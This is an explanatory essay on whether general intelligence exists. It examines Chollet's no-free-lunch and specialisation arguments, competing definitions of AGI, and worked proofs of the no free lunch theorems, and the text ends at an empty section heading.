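# Does general intelligence exist? The no free lunch theorems and the specialisation of known minds

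## The two arguments against general intelligence

General intelligence ordinarily means the ability to handle many different kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists use the phrase for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In artificial intelligence (AI), "general" contrasts with "narrow". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition of narrow AI as systems that carry out "particular functions" that once required human intelligence. A chess program is narrow because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do more or less any mental work a person can.

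Some researchers think that nothing has general intelligence, people included. François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, argued this in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The essay disputed the prediction that an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until machines far surpassed people. Chollet objected partly on the grounds that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and he gave two reasons. He wrote that we know this in the abstract from the "no free lunch" theorem, and that, more concretely, we can see that "all intelligent systems we know are highly specialized". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted both passages in his point-by-point response, MIRI's *A reply to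 Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

### Learning to pick a melon

Both arguments use a few terms from the study of learning, which an example can explain. A shopper at a market stall wants to know whether a melon will be sweet before she buys it. This is her *task*, which consists of a supply of situations and a way of scoring her answers. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives a similar formal definition. Her *training data* are the melons she has already cut open and what she remembers of each. Suppose three were yellow, heavy and sweet, and two were green, light and tasteless. Her *algorithm* is the step-by-step procedure she uses to make a guess about the next melon from those five.

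The next melon is yellow but light. Her five melons fit the rules "yellow melons are sweet" and "heavy melons are sweet" equally well, but the two rules disagree about this one. If she guesses "sweet", it is because she already leaned towards judging by colour. That lean is her *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one guess about unseen cases to another when the data allow both. Without one, she could only guess at random.

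An inductive bias can be written as a *prior*, the probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. Suppose the shopper considered only the colour rule and the weight rule, and began by giving them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Both rules predicted all five melons correctly, so seeing those melons doesn't change the probabilities, and she gives the sixth an 80% chance of being sweet. A shopper who began with the two probabilities swapped would give it a 20% chance after seeing the same five melons.

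Which shopper is the better judge of melons depends on the stalls. If colour indicates sweetness at nine stalls in ten, and weight does at the tenth, the first shopper will be right about yellow, light melons nine times in ten and the second only once. Average performance therefore depends on the *task distribution*, the set of probabilities with which different tasks arise. If the two kinds of stall were equally common, each shopper would be right half the time. The abstract argument against general intelligence depends on a *uniform average*, which counts every logically possible task equally, as this last average does for the two kinds of stall.

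### The argument from the theorem

A no free lunch theorem is a result that all learning or search algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a given kind. Blind guessing is one of those algorithms, so nothing beats it. Chollet used the result in that form: "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He went on to say that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, we can understand it only in relation to a specific problem. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

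- A1. Intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm.
- A2. No problem-solving algorithm does better than chance over all possible problems.
- A3. A general intelligence would have to do better than chance over all possible problems.
- A4. Therefore no intelligence is general.

Chollet did not state A3, but A4 does not follow without it. All the mathematics is in A2, which does not define "general". Someone can therefore accept the theorem and still reject the conclusion, by taking "general" to mean something more modest than success over everything logically possible. But if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers every octopus, person and machine, including machines nobody has built, and no experiment could overturn it.

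Chollet had partly changed his position by 2019. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he again cited the theorem, but he granted that "every possible problem" there refers to a uniform distribution, which the tasks of practical relevance in our universe would not fit. He now concluded that a learner has to make assumptions about its data, and he counted the assumptions people are born with as the source of their learning ability rather than a limit on it. He described general intelligence as "a spectrum", where a system's place depends on how wide a range of tasks it can take on and how efficiently it turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. He still rejected absolutely general intelligence as a goal for AI, but his new view allowed one system to be more general than another, which his flat denial in 2017 had not.

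The theorems are sometimes cited for a different claim. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, takes them to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026, a published conversation). A2 instead compares average scores, so an argument based on LeCun's claim would need a different premise in place of A2, with its own support.

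### The argument from known minds

The second argument needs no theorem. Chollet's examples were an octopus, whose intelligence is specialised in "the problem of being an octopus", a human, whose intelligence is specialised in being human, and the AI systems of the day, which played Go or sorted images into 10,000 known categories. In steps:

- B1. The intelligence of octopuses and other animals is specialised.
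- B2. The intelligence of humans is specialised.
- B3. The intelligence of AI systems is specialised.
- B4. These systems are a fair guide to the intelligent systems that could exist.
- B5. Therefore we have no reason to expect an unspecialised one.

This is an argument from experience, so its conclusion is weaker than A4. A single clear counterexample would sink it.

Most people would accept B1 but hesitate at B2, and Chollet spent most of his effort on B2. He imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor. He doubted that it would learn to use eight limbs, or live more than a few days, because a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grasp, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. He also said that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language afterwards, though he admitted that such evidence is scarce.

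His 2019 paper has better evidence. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a computer following one of the simplest rules, which is to keep going to the farthest unvisited point. They manage puzzles about packing shapes in two dimensions, struggle in three, and are more or less helpless in four. A computer scientist would consider these problems similar, but they are evidently different for a brain that evolved to find its way around on the ground.

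In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) use chess as their example. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him. This shows a limit to how well people can adapt to chess. It is weaker evidence that human learning is narrow, because Carlsen learned to play at a very high level with a brain that evolved for other things.

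Chollet makes a similar concession when he compares intelligence with physical fitness. If we tested people on running, swimming and sit-ups, their scores would correlate, and we could speak of general fitness, though even the fittest person alive would die on the surface of Venus. Yet bodies that evolved for running on the savanna can also climb Everest and play basketball, and Chollet calls this breadth "striking and remarkable". His examples support a sense of "specialised" in which a system performs better or learns faster on some tasks than on others because of how it is built or trained. He cannot mean that the system is narrow, since it can still be competent over an enormous range. If B5 is true, there can be no unspecialised mind, but it is far from obvious that anyone who hopes for general intelligence, or fears it, was assuming there could be.

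B3 has held up the least well. It was a fair description of AI in 2017, but the engineers who built a Go program had set out to build only that, so its narrowness was weak evidence about what they could build if they aimed for breadth. The same is true of B4. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who shared Chollet's view, argued in July 2017 that superintelligence, a mind beside which humans would look like children or ants, can be defined but is not possible. In a later note to that essay on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective, he stands by the conclusion but agrees that single AI systems can now do very well at many tasks, and he expects to see "general" AI equal to humans in his lifetime.

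### Who has taken which side

The technology writer Kevin Kelly had made the same claim before Chollet, in an April 2017 essay against the idea of a superhuman AI takeover. Kelly (2017) held that humans "do not have general purpose minds, and neither will AIs". He used no theorem and argued mainly from the engineer's rule that a design can't be best at everything. A mind built to do everything would therefore be like a Swiss army knife, passable at many jobs and excellent at none. He also observed that a squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and took this as a sign that minds differ in kind and can't be ranked on a single scale.

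LeCun has since become the view's best-known advocate. He told an audience at Columbia University in October 2024 that he hated the term AGI because humans are "highly specialized" (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). The fullest version of his case is the February 2026 paper with Goldfeder, which uses both of Chollet's arguments.

Critics answered Chollet's essay within days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies*, a blog post of December 2017, called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to show anything about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side. Yudkowsky replied the same month that the theorem averages over a universe unlike ours. LeCun later called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast.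 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

This dispute is not quite between people who expect a lot from AI and people who don't. LeCun says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Hassabis, who thinks human brains are extremely general, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

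### What turns on the answer

The dispute affects what engineers should build. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for two different AIs. Their model is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that greatly improved predictions of protein shapes by working on that task alone. They want engineers to build the strongest specialists they can and deliberately connect them where a job needs several. If they are right, a laboratory that puts most of its computing power into one broad system will fall behind the specialists in each field. They are wrong if broad systems overtake the specialists by applying to one task what they learned from others. Researchers can settle this with evidence, and the answer may well differ from task to task.

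The other question is whether a single system could surpass people at everything. Kelly thinks not. He points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo us at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of artificial minds. Hoel further concluded that warnings about superintelligence are greatly overblown, while Chollet argued specifically against the idea of runaway self-improvement.

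But denying that general intelligence exists does not commit anyone to this. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as the capacity to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to take on useful tasks that humans can't. Such a system might need time to retrain between tasks, and might never be at its best in all of them at once, but people still couldn't be sure of staying ahead of it at any task. Chollet also wrote in 2019 that we may build systems with a broader scope than human intelligence, or with more power to generalise within the same scope. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are only arguing about a word, and reply that words matter when they describe a field's goal. They argue that researchers who believe humans are general will set out to copy humans, which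 they consider too small an ambition.

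## What "general intelligence" can mean

Anyone who calls a system general should specify the range of tasks they mean and whether the system can do those tasks now or could only learn to do them. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by these two questions, and find that the range can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The second question is easier to overlook. For example, a phrasebook app can translate Finnish now but can't learn to do anything else, while an English speaker who knows no Finnish could learn the language, or bookkeeping, or the cello.

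### Every logically possible task

In the most demanding sense, which premise A3 uses, a system is general if it beats blind guessing on a uniform average over all logically possible tasks. Nearly all of those tasks have no pattern to find. Suppose the melons at a market stall were labelled "sweet" or "tasteless" in every possible way. In most of these labellings, a melon's colour and weight would be almost no help in predicting its label. The ability to learn doesn't help a system meet this standard, since A2 covers learning algorithms too.

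None of the definitions of AGI below requires this much. The widest range Chollet considered, which he called "universality", covers only tasks that could practically be tackled within our universe, and he thought even that was the wrong goal.

### Every computable environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a sense that is almost as wide but gives some tasks more weight than others. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices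 and changes its guess.

An agent's universal intelligence combines its results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is its score. E is the set of all environments, including ones that involve chance, that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

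Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because a fixed total can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, for example, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a mixture of all computer programs, likewise gives shorter programs more weight.

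This measure includes learning. The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and misses reward while finding out, so a fast learner scores higher than a slow one.

Its first drawback is that no program can compute K exactly, so a real test has to approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this is not straightforward. An earlier test by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, avoids the problem by grading puzzles with a related measure that also counts a program's running time. In one of the easier puzzles, the test-taker has to work out what follows a, d, g, j. But the test-taker only completes sequences and never acts on anything.

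The other drawback is more serious. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or what Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large enough to reorder the agents. According to *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a suitable choice of language can make any software agent optimal. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. They had no elegant way to single out one machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their interest in performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. So even the "universal" measure favours some tasks over others, and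 people can reasonably disagree about which it should favour.

Humans might not do well. Legg and Hutter expected people to cope with extremely simple environments, but pointed out that much of the brain is set up to process information from human sense organs. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might already compare well with humans.

### Broad intelligence

A more modest sense is *broad intelligence*, which is competence, or the ability to gain it, over a wide but limited range of tasks. In this sense, one system is more general than another if it does well in more kinds of environment. Pfister and Jud (2025) give a similar definition of intelligence in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*. They call an agent more intelligent if it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and starting from less knowledge. They don't say how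 to measure diversity, or how much of it would make up for a loss of efficiency.

A handyman who can do everything a plumber can, just as well, and can also wire a house is more general than the plumber, regardless of how much each job counts. But if the plumber can install gas pipes and the handyman can't, someone has to decide how much each job counts before saying which of them is more general.

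Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that such a decision is always necessary. A claim that a system is general has to specify a family of tasks, a task distribution, a scoring method and a budget of resources such as memory and computing time. Otherwise, Majumdar argues, the claim has no definite meaning, so it is neither true nor false. The proof takes any system that does better at one task than at another and sets the pass mark between its two scores. The system then passes if only the first task ever comes up and fails if only the second does.

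This is correct, but nobody would call success at a single task general. The theorem also allows comparisons that hold under every distribution. A handyman who is at least as good as the plumber at every job will have at least as high an average, however often each job comes up. A relative property can also be real. A car's fuel consumption depends on whether it is driving in town or on a motorway, but some cars still use less fuel than others.

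Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a general system from being general. The proof doesn't quite show this. Suppose a system counts as broad if it fails on at most 5% of tasks. The proof disqualifies it by moving more than 5% of the probability onto a task it can't do. A much smaller change would be enough only if the system already failed on nearly 5% of tasks.

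Another choice is how to weigh breadth against level of ability, which an ordinary average mixes together. Suppose one student gets 50% in all ten of her exams, while another gets 100% in five and zero in the other five. Both average 50%, although the first student's ability is broader. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes general intelligence to mean being good enough across all domains, and it compares AI systems under several kinds of average. One of these, the geometric mean, gives more weight to low scores. Here it is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is 50% for the first student and zero for the second.

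### Matching human breadth

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. According to the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Legg came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Most definitions since then have used people as the standard. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Hassabis has spoken of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". A system could meet the first definition but not the second, since it might do most paid work and still be very bad at something every child can do.

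The most detailed version comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They set the bar for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of one well-educated adult, and they break this down into ten abilities worth 10% each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
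- retrieving old ones accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. It places a general factor (g), common to all the tests, above the separate abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised professional know-how and physical skills, which they attribute to the body rather than the mind. Their standard is one educated person, so an AI would not need the combined knowledge of all educated people.

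Only a score of 100% signifies AGI. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth would score 90% and not qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) emphasises that this kind of definition requires parity across the whole profile. Most of the ten abilities concern what a system can do now. The main exception is storing new memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the capability to continually learn new information.

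In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with humans at a given task. They define generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). A "Competent" AGI would match the median skilled adult at most tasks, an "Expert" one would reach the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one would reach the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one would outperform everyone. Because generality depends on the threshold, a system could be general at the Competent level and narrow at the Expert level. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives a version of the grid that describes "general" as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including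 learning new skills.

The original grid has several levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. With this change, the human standard becomes a form of broad intelligence, and matching people is one point on a longer scale.

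### Learning new skills efficiently

Chollet's 2019 definition concerns learning alone. He calls intelligence a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. He objects to measuring skill because engineers can produce it by building in the answers, or by supplying so much training data that the system has already seen something close to every situation it will meet. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could have learned many other things the same way, but we can't infer this about a machine that plays well.

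Roughly, a task's contribution to the score is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

averaged over the courses of training the system might have, and then over the tasks in the chosen range, with more weight on the tasks we care about. Chollet defines the terms using the lengths of programs. *Priors* are the share of the shortest good solution that the system contains before training. *Experience* is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of that solution which is still missing after we take into account what the system started with and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if nothing is missing. If two systems reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks, but one needed twice as much prior knowledge and experience in total, it gets half the score.

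He also describes a scale of how far a system can go beyond what it has met before:

- No generalisation: a program plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position, so nothing can surprise it.
- Local generalisation: an image classifier tells cats from dogs in new photographs like the ones it trained on.
- Broad generalisation: a robot walks into a stranger's kitchen and makes coffee, coping with situations its designers did not foresee.
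- Extreme generalisation: a system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything earlier.

In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, had reached the last level. He calls this level "generality" when the range is everything within human experience, and he says that it is general only in a limited sense.

Chollet's definition conflicts with the one from Hendrycks and colleagues over what to test. They give a tenth of the marks to reading and writing. Chollet would leave out such acquired abilities, reasoning that a system that learns efficiently could easily pick them up.

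### Four hard cases

IBM's Deep Blue, the chess engine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an easy case. It has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess, a complex environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Chollet would credit the engineers with the intelligence. Morris and colleagues' grid also has a category for this kind of system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

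Whether a giant lookup table counts as intelligent depends on the definition. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up a ready-made reply to whatever anyone has said to it. Nobody could build a table that large, but Block thought such a machine would seem intelligent without being so. Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent if it succeeds in enough environments, and write that they "simply do not care" how it works. Their formula could hardly distinguish it from a machine that reasons its way to the same replies, since the formula describes every agent by the action it takes after each possible history, which amounts to a table. The machine has little intelligence under Chollet's definition, because all its answers are priors and it has nothing left to learn.

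The switchboard holds a hundred narrow programs and sends each question to the right one. It has broad intelligence if we judge it by what it can do now, and each added program makes it broader, but it isn't general at all if we judge it by what it can learn, because it can't answer a kind of question that none of its programs covers. Legg and Hutter warned that a collection of programs for number sequences, verbal analogies and so on might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless for anything else. Majumdar excludes such a "bag of independent skills" by requiring that practice on some tasks improve the average score on new ones. Hendrycks and colleagues' test would also exclude the switchboard if none of its programs could store new information.

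The last case is a program that can learn almost anything but takes far too long. Given a new task, it tries every possible program, shortest first, until one works. If it has to test each candidate by acting in the environment, its mistakes reduce its reward and therefore its universal intelligence. But if it can search between moves, the delay does not lower its score, because the formula counts turns rather than elapsed time. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They think efficiency is worth pursuing but is not part of intelligence. The agent with the highest possible score, which they call AIXI, is not computable at all.

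Chollet's main formula has the same gap, because it measures how efficiently a system uses information, and he treats computing time and energy separately. Majumdar's budget closes this gap. In practice, "can learn" has to mean "can learn in the time available". Humans would also fail many tasks if the deadline were short enough.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues think all of these definitions fail as goals for AI research. They argue that a goal should be feasible, internally consistent (so that whatever it calls general is general) and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They judge Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because strong performance in every computable environment would take unlimited resources. They find the definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues, Hassabis and Chollet inconsistent, because each calls something general that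 is tied to human abilities. They consider OpenAI's definition impossible to assess, because assessing it would require tests for an ever-growing list of jobs.

The first of these verdicts is the weakest. Legg and Hutter defined a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. Their weights also fall so steeply that a system could score well without spreading its effort evenly over infinitely many tasks. The charge of inconsistency assumes that "general" means "unlimited", which it normally doesn't. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner sends some patients to specialists. The complaint about assessment is more serious, because there is no agreed list of economically valuable work.

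They would measure their own goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, by how fast a system learns new skills, including useful ones that people lack. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but unlike him, they refuse to call the result general and don't want to measure progress against human intelligence.

This target is broad intelligence under another name, with a very high standard of performance added. It covers a wide but limited range of tasks and concerns what a system can learn. A system that met it would do well at more kinds of task than any person who has ever lived, and in that sense would be more general. The target also has the same difficulty with weights. If one system learns languages faster and another learns surgery faster, we can't say which is ahead without deciding how much each skill matters. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined, saying that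 the choice has little bearing on their argument.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the dispute is about more than a word. Besides the risk that researchers will set out to copy humans, they say that a mistaken idea of generality makes it harder to see how anyone could build AGI. These may be good reasons to retire the term, but they are not evidence that what most people mean by it doesn't exist. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that humans can do, or quickly learn, "a wide range of incredible things". Much of their disagreement with Hassabis over human abilities is about the word "general", but their case for connected specialists does not depend on it.

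## What the no free lunch theorems prove

Premise A2 is that no problem-solving algorithm does better than chance over all possible problems. Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved this for learning algorithms. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) proves that a learner's successes in some situations must be offset by equal failures in others. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares algorithms in pairs and shows that neither has an advantage over all possible situations. Wolpert credited the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. The proofs work by counting possibilities, and a case with eight of them illustrates most of the idea.

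### Three breakfasts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning. Before tasting it, she predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only how it tasted on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction rule needs one guess for the first day, two for the second (one for each possible first day), and four for the third (one for each possible pair of earlier days). That makes seven guesses with two options each, so there are 2^7 = 128 rules.

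The table shows how many mistakes three of these rules make. One rule always predicts "tasty". The other two start with "tasty", and then one predicts the same as yesterday and the other predicts the opposite.

| History | Always tasty | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
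| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every column has one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. We can prove that the other 125 rules give the same tally without checking each one. On the first day that two histories differ, any rule makes the same prediction in both, because the days before it are identical. The rule is therefore right in one history and wrong in the other, so no two histories produce the same pattern of right and wrong predictions. There are eight histories and eight possible patterns, so each pattern occurs exactly once. One pattern has no mistakes, three have one, three have two, and one has three.

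If all eight histories are equally probable, every rule makes 1.5 mistakes on average, the same as tossing a coin. Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions doesn't improve the average. If she gives "tasty" a probability of 70%, and we count 0.3 of a mistake when the oatmeal is tasty and 0.7 when it isn't, she still averages half a mistake a day. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, cautious forecasts only make very good and very bad totals rarer.

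### Counting the functions that fit

The same idea works for any finite number of inputs and outputs. A *function* gives one output for each input, like a complete list of the kinds of melon with "sweet" or "tasteless" beside each. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct outputs for m of the inputs. A function that fits these observations can take any of k values at each of the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*).

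For any unseen input and any possible output, k^(n−m−1) of the functions that fit the data give that output, because fixing it leaves one fewer input free. This number is the same for every output, so any guess the learner makes matches exactly one in k of the functions that fit the data.

In Ebtekar and colleagues' example, the inputs and outputs are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Where does 0 go? Most people would guess 0. But 19^16 functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19^15 of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible values. One function that sends it to 9 is

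x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

with arithmetic that wraps round from 18 to 0, much as a clock wraps round from 12 to 1.

To prove the theorem for learning, we fix the training inputs and group all k^n functions by their outputs on those inputs. The learner gets the same data from every function in a group, so it makes the same guesses about the unseen inputs. By the count above, each guess is wrong for a fraction (k − 1)/k of the group. This fraction is the same for every group, unseen input and learner, so it is also the average error over all functions. With two possible outputs, it is 1/2. A learner that guesses partly at random has the same average error, because it is a mixture of deterministic learners.

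Wolpert applied the theorem to *cross-validation*, a common way to choose between learning algorithms. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains every candidate on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the held-back part. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the worst one. Wolpert showed that the two methods do equally well on the uniform average. This follows directly from the theorem, because a fixed list of candidates with a fixed way of choosing among them is itself a procedure that turns data into guesses.

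### Why only unseen cases count

The theorem is about inputs that were not in the training data. If training inputs counted too, a learner could beat chance by memorising them. In another of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's examples, a bowl of oats is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner that has tasted six of them can memorise those and guess the other two. Averaged over all labellings, it gets one of the eight kinds wrong, while a learner that ignores its data gets four wrong. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains that he left out the seen cases because people are not usually interested in a learner's ability to reproduce its training data.

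Most learning theory includes inputs the learner has already seen when measuring expected error, but this often makes little practical difference compared with leaving them out. Drawing on work by Roos and colleagues, Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, which gives about a trillion possible inputs, and they assume that each is equally probable. Even with nearly a million training examples, the two measures of expected error differ by less than about one in a million, because the learner has almost certainly not seen the next input before.

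So the focus on unseen cases does not explain how the theorem can be consistent with the guarantees learning theorists have proved. One guarantee covers a learner that starts with a fixed list of rules and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on its training data. If the list has 1,000 rules and the learner gets 10,000 independent examples, its expected error is within two percentage points of that of the best rule on the list, whatever the true connection between inputs and outputs. But the best rule on the list may itself be poor. If a trillion inputs have random labels, even the best of 1,000 rules will almost certainly be no more useful than a coin toss, so the learner gains nothing by coming close to it.

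### Searching instead of predicting

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, where an algorithm tries options one at a time in the hope of finding a good one. A baker who adjusts a recipe after tasting each loaf is searching in this sense. The problem is a function f that gives every option a value, and the theorem is

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b), with both sums over every possible function f

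Here a and b are any two search algorithms, m is the number of different options each has tried, and d is any list of m values in the order the algorithm finds them. P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that a finds exactly that list when the problem is f. If a makes no random choices, this probability is 1 or 0, so the sum counts the problems on which a would find d. Because the sums for a and b are equal, any score that depends only on the list, such as the best value so far, has the same average over all problems for both algorithms.

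The proof uses the same count as before. A deterministic algorithm always starts with the same option. For the list to be d, the function must give that option the first value in d. That value determines which option the algorithm tries next, and the function must give that option the second value in d, and so on. The list therefore fixes the function's values at m options and leaves the other n − m free, so exactly k^(n−m) functions produce d, whichever algorithm we chose.

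An algorithm that moves towards better options therefore does no better, on this average, than one that moves towards worse ones. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003) gives the average number of tries every algorithm needs to find a good enough option as (n + 1)/(g + 1), where n is the number of options and g is the number that are good enough. With 99 options, that is 50 tries if only one is good enough and 10 if nine are.

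Wolpert and Macready counted only distinct options, so trying the same recipe again does not count. Many practical algorithms revisit options, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that these algorithms break the theorem's conditions. For example, a baker who keeps repeating failed recipes will do worse than one who remembers which ones failed.

### Matching the algorithm to the problem

In his 2020 account, Wolpert treats the tie between algorithms as secondary. What he thinks matters most is a formula that holds for any task distribution. An algorithm's expected score is

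Σ P(f) × (the algorithm's expected score on f), summed over every function f

P(f), the probability of meeting problem f, depends only on the world, and the other factor depends only on the algorithm. Success depends on how well the two match, as it did for the melon shoppers. Wolpert gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it, and he presumes that their algorithms now suit the kinds of route-finding problem they care about.

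A uniform P(f) is one special case, in which every algorithm gets the same total. Wolpert says the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating a uniform distribution, which he calls a tool for proving results about other distributions. Rao and colleagues had already objected that Schaffer's way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe (*For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, 1995).

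Wolpert also argues that it isn't enough to know that P(f) is uneven. Suppose the woman with the oatmeal learns that her breakfasts follow some pattern, but not which one. The pattern might favour either "same as yesterday" or "opposite of yesterday", so she can't justify choosing one over the other until she knows something about the pattern itself.

### A version without an average

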